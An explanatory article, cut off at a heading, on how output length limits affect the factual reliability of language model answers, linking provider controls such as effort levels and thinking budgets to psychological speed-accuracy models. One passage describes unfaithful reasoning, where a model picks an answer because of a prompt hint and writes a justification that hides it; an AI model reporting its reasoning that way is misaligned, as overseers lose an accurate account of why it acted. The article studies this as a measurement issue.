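# Output length limits and the factual reliability of language model answers

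## What a length limit restricts and how reliability is measured

Developers who build products on large language models usually limit how much the models write. They can ask for two sentences, stop every response at about 500 words, or reduce the amount of reasoning a model does before it replies. How these length limits affect the accuracy of the answers depends a good deal on which text they remove.

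A length limit can restrict the work a model needs to do to find the answer, or only the room it has to report that work, including any doubts and qualifications. The same instruction can do either, depending on the model, so an experiment that only compares "short" with "long" can easily confuse the two effects.

### Why a token is both computation and message

A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model produces tokens one at a time. At each step the network reads the question together with everything it has written so far, assigns a probability to each possible next token, and picks one. It adds that token to the text and runs again. Microsoft, in its documentation for developers, compares the process to a programming loop in which n tokens take n iterations. In symbols, the probability that a model gives the answer y, with T tokens, to a question x is

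p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Each factor on the right requires another run of the network, so a longer text takes more computation. Each token also becomes an input to every later step. A model that has written "Marie Curie died in 1934" can use that date when calculating her age at death. The same words are also part of the message the reader sees.

Reasoning models separate these two functions. They first write reasoning tokens, a working text that the user often cannot see, and then the visible answer. OpenAI says reasoning takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. A sample response in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* has 348 output tokens, of which 312 were for reasoning and about 36 for the visible answer.

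Suppose someone asks how many years separated the deaths of two minor composers and wants only a number in reply. A reasoning model can recall both dates and subtract them in its hidden text before answering, so leaving the dates out of the answer probably removes nothing the model needed. A model with no reasoning phase can only do this work in the answer itself, so limiting the answer to a single number removes the working as well as the explanation. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* advises developers who turn reasoning off to encourage the model to outline its steps before answering.

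A model that loses computation to a length limit is like a person who must decide in a hurry, a situation psychologists describe with speed-accuracy models. The loss matters only if the model still had something to work out. A model is compute-limited on a question when it has learned the relevant facts but has not yet extracted or combined them. It is information-limited when it never learned the fact, and then more test-time compute (computation during the answer rather than during training) cannot supply it. The difference is clearest on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents.

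An experimenter can isolate the effect of lost computation by varying the amount of reasoning while keeping the form of the answer constant. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) did this with 14 reasoning models in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, always prompting the models to put the final answer on its own line.

### Why developers impose limits

The most obvious reason to limit output length is cost. Providers charge by the token, and they charge the same rate for hidden reasoning as for visible text. Speed is the other major reason. Microsoft gives total response time as the time to the first token plus the average time between tokens multiplied by the number of tokens. If the first token took half a second and each later one took a fiftieth of a second, a response of 1,000 tokens would take about 20 seconds and one of 100 tokens would take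 about two and a half. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* gives a rule of thumb that halving the output may roughly halve the wait. OpenAI's help pages also mention relevance, since a long answer can make it harder to find what the user wanted.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes problems with two such limits in its coding tool, Claude Code, in spring 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long thinking could make the interface appear frozen. Users reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. On April 16, it added word limits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The limits were 25 words between tool calls (requests to run a program or a search) and 100 words for a final response, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had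 found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and it removed the limits on April 20.

The complaint was about coding quality, so it is not direct evidence about factual accuracy. But the word limits may have reduced some of the model's computation as well as the length of its messages, because the model reads its own notes between tool calls when it chooses the next step.

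### The controls and what each one touches

| Control | Reasoning | Visible answer | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be brief | Usually little effect | Shortens it | No |
| Hard cap on output | Can cut it off | Can cut it off or leave it empty | Yes |
| Effort or thinking level | Shortens it | Varies by model | No |
| Thinking budget | Shortens it | Little direct effect | Roughly |
| Verbosity setting | Little effect | Shortens it | No |
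| Budget forcing | Ends or prolongs it | Little direct effect | Yes |
| Length penalty in training | Depends on the tokens it counts | Depends on the tokens it counts | No |

A length limit can be an instruction in the prompt, such as "Write a 50-word summary", but the model may miss the target. Instructions can also be used to reduce reasoning. Anthropic suggests "Answer directly without deliberating" for turns that need little thought, but says it does not reliably work on Claude Haiku 5.5. Older instructions to be brief may no longer be needed. GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default than its predecessors, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to revisit any "be concise" in their prompts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* warns that such phrases can make responses too brief. It recommends telling the model to keep the required facts, decisions, caveats and next steps, and to cut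 introductions and repetition first.

A hard cap stops generation at a fixed number of tokens. The setting is called max_tokens at Anthropic and max_output_tokens at OpenAI and Google. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the infrastructure enforces the cutoff without changing how a Gemini model allocates its reasoning. At all three companies, reasoning and the answer count toward the same cap, so a model can reach it while still reasoning and return an empty reply, which the customer still pays for. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting. A researcher who scores an empty reply as "I don't know" will count a truncated response as a cautious one.

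**Effort levels** let developers request more or less reasoning without fixing an amount. OpenAI's `reasoning.effort` runs from `none` to `max`, although GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept `none`. Google's `thinking_level` runs from `minimal` to `high`, and Anthropic's `effort` from `low` to `max`, with the available levels differing by model. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting is meant to affect everything Claude writes, but on Claude Fable 5.2 it barely changes the length of replies, and Anthropic tells developers to control length through the prompt instead.

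Lower effort also means fewer tool calls, which matters for factual accuracy. Anthropic cautions that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort in long agent prompts. An error caused by not looking something up is different from one caused by too little thinking. Google recommends minimal or low thinking for simple fact retrieval, such as answering "Where was DeepMind founded?"

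A **thinking budget** specifies a number of reasoning tokens. Google introduced its thinkingBudget setting with the Gemini 2.5 models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro it accepts values from 128 to 32,768, or −1 to let the model adjust the amount to the request. Some smaller models also accept 0, which turns reasoning off. A model may overshoot or undershoot the budget, according to the older edition of Google's *Gemini thinking*. Providers are moving away from this control. Google recommends levels instead from Gemini 3 onward, and models in the Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 generation return an error if a request contains a fixed budget, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*. Zhao and colleagues set token budgets on Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and at the lowest settings Gemini often failed to complete its reasoning. It is uncertain how far such results apply to effort levels, where the model chooses when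 to stop.

OpenAI's `text.verbosity` setting can be low, medium or high. Lowering it shortens the visible answer but leaves the model's approach to reasoning mostly the same, and OpenAI says this can improve or reduce quality. Of the commercial settings, it comes closest to restricting only the length of the visible answer.

**Budget forcing** is a research technique that requires access to the reasoning text itself. When an open model from the DeepSeek or Qwen families was about to end its reasoning, Zhao and colleagues appended the word "Wait" to make it continue. Researchers can also shorten the reasoning by inserting the marker that closes it, so that the model has to answer from whatever it has reached.

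A developer can also train a model with a length penalty, which lowers its reward for long outputs. The model then learns to be brief, and no setting on a later request removes the penalty.

### Correct, wrong and abstained

When a question has a known answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". Zhao and colleagues had another language model, gpt-4o-mini, compare each response with a reference answer and label it correct, incorrect or not attempted. They checked 300 of these labels against human judgments and found two disagreements.

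Write C, W and A for the number of correct, wrong and abstained responses, and N for their sum. Then

- accuracy = C / N
- hallucination rate = W / N
- abstention rate = A / N
- error rate among answered questions = W / (C + W)

Accuracy here gives no credit for an abstention, the same as for a wrong answer. In an invented example, a model answers the same 1,000 questions twice, once with a short reasoning budget and once with a long one.

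| | Short budget | Long budget |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 | 420 |
| Wrong | 200 | 380 |
| Abstained | 400 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 42% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 38% |
| Error rate among answered questions | 33% | 47.5% |

With the long budget, the model attempted 200 more questions than with the short one, giving 20 more correct answers and 180 more wrong ones. Accuracy alone reflects the small gain but not the added errors. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose each correct answer earns one point, each abstention earns nothing, and each wrong answer loses k points. The short budget scores 400 − 200k and the long one 420 − 380k, so the long budget scores higher only when k is below 20/180, or one ninth. A user who thinks a wrong answer does more than a ninth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer the short budget.

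Totals can also obscure how many answers became correct or incorrect. A net gain of 20 might mean 20 newly correct answers and no losses, or 60 gains and 40 losses. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to compare the results for each question across the two conditions, as Zhao and colleagues did when they traced where additional errors came from.

A model's abstention rate can also change with the prompt. The researchers' standard prompt asked models to answer only when they were sure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions with this prompt, so the researchers dropped the explicit instruction for those two models.

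### Long answers, confidence and faithfulness

A biography or a medical explanation contains many claims, so labeling the whole answer "correct" or "wrong" is too coarse. Researchers split such an answer into separate factual statements and check each one. Factual precision is the share of those statements that are true. Coverage is the number of relevant true facts the answer contains, or the share of them if a list is available. Measuring precision alone would favor a model that writes almost nothing. Suppose there are 25 relevant facts about a person. A long biography with 20 statements, of which 16 are true and on the list and four are false, has a precision of 80% and a coverage of 64%. A short one with five true statements from the list has a precision of 100% but a coverage of only 20%.

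Calibration concerns confidence. If a model attaches "80% sure" to a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts n answers into M groups, or bins, by stated confidence, and calculates

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where the sum runs over the M bins, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Zero means perfect agreement. Return to the 1,000 questions and suppose that the model says "80%" on every answer it gives. With the short budget 66.7% of its answers are right, for an ECE of 0.133. With the long budget 52.5% are right and the ECE is 0.275. A low ECE has its own weakness, since a model that said "67%" every time under the short budget would score almost perfectly without helping anyone tell its good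 answers from its bad ones.

Confidence is also getting harder to measure from outside. Researchers can measure it from a model's token probabilities, but OpenAI does not offer these for GPT-6.2. They can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Stating a number takes up part of the visible answer, and a strict length limit may not leave room for it.

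Faithfulness has two senses. Source faithfulness means that a summary or answer agrees with the document it is based on. A summary that reports the document's 21% as 12% is unfaithful, but one that accurately repeats a mistake in the document is faithful, even though it is false. Reasoning faithfulness means that the written reasoning matches what actually produced the answer. The reasoning is unfaithful if, for example, a model chooses option B because the prompt hinted at it, then writes a justification that never mentions the hint. Outsiders can rarely test this on the leading commercial models, because OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning text and Google provides summaries of it.

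## Speed-accuracy models and what they predict for language models

People who decide in a hurry make more mistakes, and psychologists have models that predict how many more. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first measurement of this tradeoff in a choice task to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. Henmon sorted the answers by response time and found that accuracy varied with it in an orderly way.

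Later speed-accuracy models describe how people gather evidence and when they stop and commit to an answer. In a language model, this process corresponds to the reasoning, whether hidden or written out in the answer. Speed-accuracy models do not cover the length of the answer, because people in the experiments usually just press a button. They therefore do not predict the effect of a limit that only leaves a language model less room to report a finished decision.

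### From Wald's test to the diffusion model

The mathematics of speed-accuracy models began in statistics in the 1940s, when Abraham Wald and Alan Turing independently showed how to choose between two hypotheses by examining evidence one item at a time. In Wald's version, the sequential probability ratio test, the decision-maker updates the odds after each item and stops once the odds pass a preset limit. A stricter limit reduces errors but requires more evidence.

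Becker tested this on people in 1958. Participants looked at cards with letters on them and could take as many as they wanted before deciding which distribution the cards came from. Suppose one deck has two Ps for every Q and the other has equal numbers. A P multiplies the odds in favor of the P-heavy deck by (2/3)/(1/2), or 4/3, and a Q multiplies them by (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. Starting from even odds, the sequence P, P, Q, P, P brings them to (4/3)⁴ × 2/3, about 2.1 to 1. Someone willing to be wrong 5% of the time has to wait for odds of 19 to 1 in either direction, which takes about 50 cards on average. Someone willing to be wrong 20% of the time can stop at 4 to 1, which takes fewer than 20 on average. Becker's participants behaved roughly as Wald's test predicts.

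In 1960 Stone applied the same idea to perception. In Stone's random walk model, a person keeps a running total of noisy evidence. Evidence for one option pushes the total up and evidence for the other pushes it down, until it reaches an upper or a lower decision threshold and the person responds. The diffusion model is the same process in continuous time. It has a drift v, the average rate at which evidence favors the correct answer, and an amount of noise s. If the total starts midway between thresholds at +z and −z, then

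- error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2vz/s²))
- mean decision time = (z/v) × tanh(vz/s²)

Here tanh is a function that climbs from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. The quantity 2vz/s² is the logarithm of the odds that the response is correct, so it plays the same part as the limit in Wald's test. With v and s both set to 1, the formulas give:

| Threshold z | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
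| 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.93 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowers the error rate by 15 percentage points and adds about half a unit of time. Raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the error rate by only 10 more points and adds more than twice as much time.

With zero drift, the evidence favors neither option. The error rate is then 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, at every threshold, and the mean decision time is z²/s². Doubling the threshold therefore quadruples the mean decision time without improving accuracy. The process still ends in a response, because noise alone eventually carries the total to one of the thresholds.

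This gives a prediction for each of the two kinds of question from the previous section. A compute-limited question has positive drift, so cutting the reasoning short should lower accuracy. An information-limited question has zero drift, so a model that never learned when a composer died should do no better after 10,000 reasoning tokens than after 100. Chance accuracy is also far below 50% on an open question, where a guess could be any date.

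Drift can also be negative if what the model learned is false. With v = −1, the error rate is 73% at the lowest threshold in the table, 88% at the middle one and 98% at the highest. More deliberation makes the wrong answer more likely because most of the evidence supports it.

Models of this type now dominate the field. *Toward a unified view of the speed-accuracy trade-off* (Standage, Wang and colleagues, 2015) calls them "bounded integration" models. These models predict the full spread of response times for correct and wrong answers, as well as the averages. It is less clear that the brain works by moving a threshold. Heitz and Schall trained monkeys to search a display under instructions to favor speed or accuracy, and the monkeys' behavior fitted a model with a lower threshold when speed was favored. But neurons in an area that controls eye movements reached a higher level of activity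 before the fast choices, the opposite of what the model assumes. Brain-imaging studies in people also indicate that time pressure changes more than the threshold. A lower threshold is therefore a good summary of hurried behavior but probably not a complete account of its cause. The claim that an effort setting "lowers the threshold" of a language model needs the same caution.

### Accuracy as a function of time

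To see the whole tradeoff, experimenters vary the available time and plot accuracy against it. The curve usually stays at chance for a short while, rises steeply and then levels off. A common formula for it, for times t after the onset t₀, is

accuracy(t) = p₀ + (p_max − p₀) × (1 − exp(−r(t − t₀)))

where p₀ is accuracy at chance, t₀ is the onset, or the earliest time at which responses beat chance, r is the rate of improvement, and p_max is the asymptote, the best accuracy the person reaches with unlimited time. Take an invented two-choice task with p₀ = 50%, p_max = 90%, an onset of 0.2 seconds and a rate of 5 per second. Accuracy is 75% at 0.4 seconds, 85% at 0.6 and almost 90% at 1.2. The last doubling of time adds only about five points.

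Two groups can differ on only part of this curve. Heitz and Engle asked people to identify the middle letter in strings such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. People with high and low working memory capacity started at about the same accuracy and reached about the same asymptote, but their accuracy rose at different rates. Testing at a single deadline could have shown a large gap or none, depending on the deadline.

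The same applies to comparing language models at a single reasoning budget. A model that is less accurate than another at 2,000 tokens may have a lower asymptote, or may need more tokens to reach the same one. If accuracy does not change between two budgets, both may be on the plateau, or both may be too small for accuracy to have started rising.

For factual questions, the asymptote depends on what the model learned. Imagine 100 two-choice questions, of which 50 have a drift of 1 because the model learned the truth, 30 have a drift of zero, and 20 have a drift of −1 because it learned a falsehood. Overall accuracy would be 57%, 61% and 64% at the three thresholds in the earlier table, and no threshold would raise it above 65%. A higher threshold would improve accuracy on the first group but reduce it on the last.

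### Guesses and deadlines

Some psychologists doubted that people accumulate evidence gradually. Ollman proposed that people mix immediate guesses with slow, careful decisions, and that time pressure only changes the proportions. This fast-guess model predicts that as the proportions change, average speed and accuracy move along a straight line between those of pure guessing and those of careful decisions. Yellott tested the model with a color task and found that the estimated times for guesses and careful decisions hardly changed with the deadline, as the model requires.

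The color task was probably so easy that people had to guess to meet the deadlines. Swensson had people make a harder judgment, which of two rectangles was longer, and set aside the responses that looked like guesses. Accuracy in the remaining responses still varied with time. Reed let people respond only when a signal appeared, which rules out fast guesses, and accuracy still rose with time. The fast-guess model also implies that errors are on average quicker than correct responses, which is often untrue.

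Swensson's own proposal was a deadline model, in which a person works on the problem until they solve it or an internal timer runs out, in which case they guess. This implies slow errors, but the errors in Swensson's data were not slow. In real experiments, errors are sometimes faster than correct responses and sometimes slower, and neither mixture can produce both patterns. Sequential sampling models can produce both with some added assumptions. People do guess, especially under extreme pressure, but guessing cannot explain the whole tradeoff.

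The deadline model may suit a truncated language model better than it suited people. Some calculations produce nothing usable until the last step, so a language model that has to stop earlier can only guess. If 100 questions each need a different number of tokens, average accuracy will rise smoothly with the budget, even though the answer to each question changes from a guess to the right answer at a single point. A smooth average curve is therefore only weak support for the idea that evidence accumulates gradually. To test that idea, a researcher would have to cut off the reasoning on the same question at many points and see whether the chance of a correct answer rises gradually or jumps.

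### Laboratory methods and model controls

Psychologists have several ways to make people trade accuracy for speed. Some get people to settle for less evidence, while others interrupt them without changing how much evidence they require. Most of these methods have a counterpart among the controls on language models.

| Laboratory method | Closest model control | Effect on the person's threshold |
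|---|---|---|
| Verbal instruction to be quick | Instruction to be brief, or effort level | Changes it |
| Deadline known in advance | Announced token budget | Changes it |
| Payoffs for speed and accuracy | Length penalty in training | Changes it |
| Unpredictable signal to respond | Forced truncation | Leaves it alone and interrupts |
| Free response with an occasional signal | Hard cap that most outputs never reach | Leaves it alone and interrupts some responses |

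**Verbal instructions** are the most common method and the least precise. People interpret "respond quickly" differently, drift back to their usual pace, and can maintain at most about three distinct levels of urgency. The standard instruction to be both fast and accurate is also contradictory, and developers routinely make a similar request when they ask a language model for accuracy and brevity in the same prompt. The effect of "be brief" also depends on where the model reasons. In a reasoning model, it usually shortens only the visible answer, which does not change anything like a decision threshold. The instruction is closer to the laboratory one when the model reasons in its answer.

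People can prepare for a deadline they know about. In theory, they should accept less and less evidence as it approaches, so responses at the last moment should be barely better than chance. Standage and colleagues describe an experiment by Karsilar and colleagues in which accuracy dipped slightly near the deadline but stayed well above chance, and a model with a constant evidence threshold fitted the data. People seem to choose a level of caution before the trial and keep it. We can't assume that a language model with an announced budget does the same, because it can plan around the budget only if the number appears in its input and its training taught it to use that number.

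**Response signals** come at unpredictable moments, so the person starts each trial in the same state, and an early signal forces a response from partial information. Budget forcing does the same to a language model when a researcher ends its reasoning without warning. Late signals are hard to interpret because the person may have already decided and be waiting for the signal. Researchers can easily fix this problem with a language model because they can see which runs ended on their own before the cutoff and analyze those separately.

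A related method, RT titration, lets people respond when they are ready and interrupts them only occasionally. A hard cap works much the same way if the model isn't told about it, because short outputs finish normally and long ones stop partway.

Dambacher and Hübner compared deadlines with response signals in the same people on the same task. The two methods gave similar curves, with somewhat lower accuracy under signals. Heitz's explanation is that the same stimulus feeds the decision in both cases, but a known deadline allows some preparation. An equivalent test for language models would compare an announced budget with an unannounced cutoff at the same number of tokens. A model with the budget in its input could choose a shorter method, such as estimating instead of calculating exactly, so a difference in accuracy between the two conditions would measure how much planning helps.

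**Payoffs** set the value of speed relative to accuracy. In Fitts's experiments, a fast correct response earned one point and a slow wrong one lost a point. To encourage speed, Fitts deducted 0.5 points for a slow correct response and only 0.1 for a fast error. To encourage accuracy, Fitts swapped the two penalties. Swensson simplified this by giving D − k × RT for a correct response and −k × RT for an error, where RT is the response time. A simple length penalty in training has the same form, with tokens in place of time. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, writing another 1,000 tokens increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

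People learn a payoff scheme over a series of trials and can unlearn it when the scheme changes, whereas a language model learns its length penalty in training and keeps it. Training can also change the drift as well as the threshold. Standage and colleagues point out that people become both faster and more accurate as they learn a task, which the diffusion model represents mainly as an increase in drift. So if a model writes half as much after training with a length penalty, it may be stopping with less evidence, or it may be gaining more evidence from each token. Researchers can only tell by measuring accuracy at several lengths before and after training. A lower threshold moves the model back along the same curve of accuracy against length, while a higher drift makes it more accurate at the same length.

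### Why slow responses can be the less accurate ones

A between-condition tradeoff compares performance under different limits, for example average accuracy at a short deadline and a long one. A within-condition tradeoff compares fast and slow responses under the same limit. Accuracy can rise with response time in one comparison and fall in the other, even in the simplest diffusion model.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with a drift of 2, and half are hard, with a drift of 0.5. Noise is 1, and the person answers every question twice, once with a threshold of 1 and once with a threshold of 2.

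| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy questions | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Errors on hard questions | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| Errors overall | 14.3% | 6.0% |
| Mean time of correct responses | 0.67 | 1.96 |
| Mean time of wrong responses | 0.90 | 3.04 |

Responses take longer under the higher threshold, which more than halves the errors. Yet under each threshold, wrong responses are slower on average than correct ones, because hard questions take longer and also produce most of the errors. For any single question in this model, correct and wrong responses take equally long on average, and longer deliberation does not cause the errors.

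Heitz makes the same point with simulated data. Accuracy rose from 50% to 70% to 90% across three increasingly long deadlines. But within each deadline, the relationship between accuracy and response time depended only on how fast errors were. Accuracy fell with response time when errors were slightly slower than correct responses, stayed level when they were equally fast, and rose when they were slightly faster.

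Psychologists use these patterns to infer what caused the errors. *Fast and slow errors* (van Maanen, Katsimpokis and van Campen, 2018) lists the usual interpretations. Fast errors suggest that something triggered the response before the person had processed the question, as when a light on the left makes people press the left button. Slow errors sometimes indicate growing urgency. Errors spread evenly over fast and slow responses are consistent with a simple change in threshold.

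The usual way to find the pattern is to sort responses into bins by time and calculate the accuracy in each one, but the result can depend on how many bins the researcher chooses and where their edges fall. Van Maanen and colleagues recommend fitting a curve to the individual responses instead:

p(correct | t) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + exp(b(t − d) + c/(t − d)))

Here a sets the highest accuracy, b sets how steeply accuracy falls among slow responses, c sets how it rises among fast ones, and d sets the time of the earliest possible response. If b and c are both zero, accuracy does not depend on time. Researchers who sort a language model's answers by token count face the same problem with bins and could use the same remedy.

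Language models often produce the slow-error pattern. In *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models*, for instance, four of six models responded faster to the surgery questions they got right. The models set their own response times and probably took longer on the hard questions, so such a result doesn't show that a shorter limit would make a model more accurate.

To find out what a limit does, someone has to impose it. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, proposes assigning token budgets at random to repeated runs of the same model on the same question, with a common procedure for extracting an answer when the budget runs out. The quantity of interest is

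p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

where "do" means that the experimenter sets the budget B instead of observing how much the model happened to write. If this probability rises with b, more reasoning helps on average, even if the longest runs are still the ones most often wrong.

### Token counts and human response times

All of this treats tokens as a stand-in for time, so it matters whether language models use more tokens on problems that take people longer. Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, drawn from seven types, and compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they used tokens because the seconds a model takes depend more on its hardware than on the problem. Arithmetic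 took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens. Puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of colored grids took people the most time and the models the most tokens.

For DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between token counts and human response times was 0.57 within a problem type and 0.97 across types. The 0.57 correlation means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times between problems of one type. The 0.97 figure is based on only seven averages. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found a similar relationship in a practical task. The length of three leading models' reasoning predicted how long people took to make the same moderation decisions.

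Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that a correlation does not show that the tokens help the model solve the problem. They ran gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, under five effort conditions, one of which removed the reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. On 12 addition problems, the model wrote about as much for single-digit numbers as for double-digit ones, although people took longer over the double-digit sums. The researchers suggest that models write more about hard problems because their training data paired hard problems with long demonstrations.

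The flat accuracy could mean that the model had already reached the plateau of the speed-accuracy curve. Consistent with this, Wang left arithmetic out of a later analysis because every reasoning model was close to perfect on it. But then the token counts on those tasks would reflect how much the model wrote, not how much reasoning it needed, which is close to the objection.

In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) ran two gpt-oss models on six tasks at low, medium and high effort to test how the effort setting affects the match with human times. The match was almost identical at each level, with average correlations across task types of 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892. Token counts also barely changed, and on arithmetic the models used about as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training has already determined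 how a model divides its reasoning among problems.

This is evidence that an effort label is not a substitute for measuring length. It is weaker evidence that the match with human times is robust, because a setting that hardly changes the reasoning is unlikely to disturb the match. Hu and Wang acknowledge that a failed manipulation would make the result uninformative, and their statistical tests were inconclusive. Even an effective setting might leave the correlation unchanged. They correlated the logarithms of tokens and times, so doubling the tokens on every problem would not have changed the correlation within each task. A higher threshold, which lengthens every decision, could have a similar effect.

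Their arithmetic results weaken the claim that token counts don't depend on difficulty. Across 168 problems, they compared harder and easier versions, such as sums with and without carrying. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons.

People and models look less alike when attempts at the same problem are compared. Wang reanalyzed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released. On the colored-grid puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models' successful attempts were about a fifth shorter than their failed ones. The differences were in the same directions on a set of intuitive reasoning problems. On a third task, about relations between things, successful attempts were longer for both people and models in separate analyses, though each model made only five to eight errors. The data contain one attempt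 per model per problem, so the comparison is between different models, not repeated attempts by the same model.

Some of the people seem to have given up. In the quickest quarter of failed attempts at the grid puzzles, the median person made 16 edits, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. A standard diffusion process doesn't account for giving up, because it always runs until it reaches a threshold. Wang suggests that people stop when further work no longer looks promising, whereas a language model may keep searching after it has stopped being useful.

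### Length as a trait of the model

Psychologists who design tests have another way to use response times, one that makes no assumption about how people decide. They treat speed as a trait alongside ability. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, adapted this to language models, with the length of the written reasoning in place of response time. For model i and question j,

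- P(correct) = Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ)
- log Tᵢⱼ ~ Normal(ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ, λⱼ)

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and τᵢ its speed. Φ turns a score into a probability. The parameter bⱼ is higher for easier questions, and aⱼ is how sharply a question separates able models from weak ones. Tᵢⱼ is the number of reasoning tokens, ωⱼ the typical log length for that question, φⱼ its sensitivity to speed and λⱼ the leftover variance. The parameter ρ is the correlation between ability and speed across models. In a hypothetical example with ω = 7 and φ = 0.5, a slow model (τ = −1) would typically write about 1,800 tokens and a fast one (τ = 1) about 670.

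Xu and colleagues fitted this speed-accuracy model to more than 80 open language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of competition mathematics problems. On all four sets, more capable models tended to be slower, meaning that they wrote more. Using output length together with accuracy also gave better predictions of which questions a model would get right than using accuracy alone.

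A developer cannot infer from this correlation between models what will happen if one model has to write less, because training could have produced ability and long reasoning together. The equations also contain no threshold that a developer could move. As Xu and colleagues note, each model determined its own length, so the data contain no imposed limits.

### Time pressure in people and in prompts

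Telling a model to hurry is different from giving it less computation. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, examined both, using judgments about whether someone broke a rule. In their cases, the wording of a rule conflicts with its purpose. For example, if an apartment bans shoes to keep the floor clean, someone who wears brand-new shoes inside violates the wording of the rule but doesn't undermine its purpose.

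Researchers gave models instructions that described time pressure and compared the results with data from people under real time pressure. Some models ignored the instructions, and the human pattern appeared most clearly in smaller models. Changing the system prompt and the rating scale altered these time-pressure effects much more than it altered the effects of a rule's wording and purpose. The researchers then varied reasoning effort, a closer equivalent to limiting a person's time. Most models showed no detectable change, though gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more weight to a rule's purpose at higher effort.

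These judgments have no factual answer, so the study measures shifts in decisions rather than errors. It also exposes a problem with prompts such as "you have four seconds", which do not themselves reduce the model's computation. If the answers change while the token count stays the same, the model may be imitating what a hurried person would say. Researchers who want to test the effect of reduced computation need to check that the reasoning got shorter.

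### New evidence and self-written evidence

These models differ from a language model mainly in where the evidence comes from. Each card in Becker's experiment gave the participant new information about the deck, and a person looking at two lines keeps getting new information while they look. A language model answering a closed-book question gets no outside information after it has read the question. Its only new "evidence" is the text it generates, and each token of that text depends on the earlier tokens and on what the model stored in training.

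Reasoning can still help, since a model may need many steps to combine facts it has learned. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) built a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions from it. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' ability to draw conclusions. People also answer from memory, and Roger Ratcliff introduced the diffusion model to psychology in 1978 as a theory of memory retrieval. In the model's terms, some of the useful information is present from the start, and the drift represents the process of extracting it.

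The treatment of noise is harder to carry over. Waiting helps in the diffusion model because random errors at different moments cancel out. If n pieces of evidence each have a noise variance of s², and any two of them have a correlation of q, their average has a variance of

s² × (q + (1 − q)/n)

With independent noise, q is zero and 100 pieces reduce the variance to 1% of its original value. With q = 0.5, the variance never falls below half its original value, however many pieces there are. The steps in a language model's reasoning come from the same network and build on each other, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model writes down a wrong date, later steps may use it repeatedly, and a thousand more tokens can make the mistake look better supported without adding evidence.

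The basic diffusion model also has only two responses and no way to decline. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers or output "I don't know", and a length limit may change how often it declines to answer.

The analogy fits better when a model can search. Retrieving a document provides new information, as drawing a card does, and deciding to stop searching is like deciding to stop drawing cards. If lower effort makes the model skip a search, the model answers with less evidence as well as less reasoning.

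## Instructions to be brief

The best-known evidence that asking for a short answer can make a language model less truthful comes from Phare, a benchmark built by Giskard, a company that sells testing and security tools for AI systems. Dora (2025) announced the first results in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* in April 2025, and Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) described the full method in *Phare* a few weeks later. Giskard has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing, but it published the code and part of the data.

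### The Phare test

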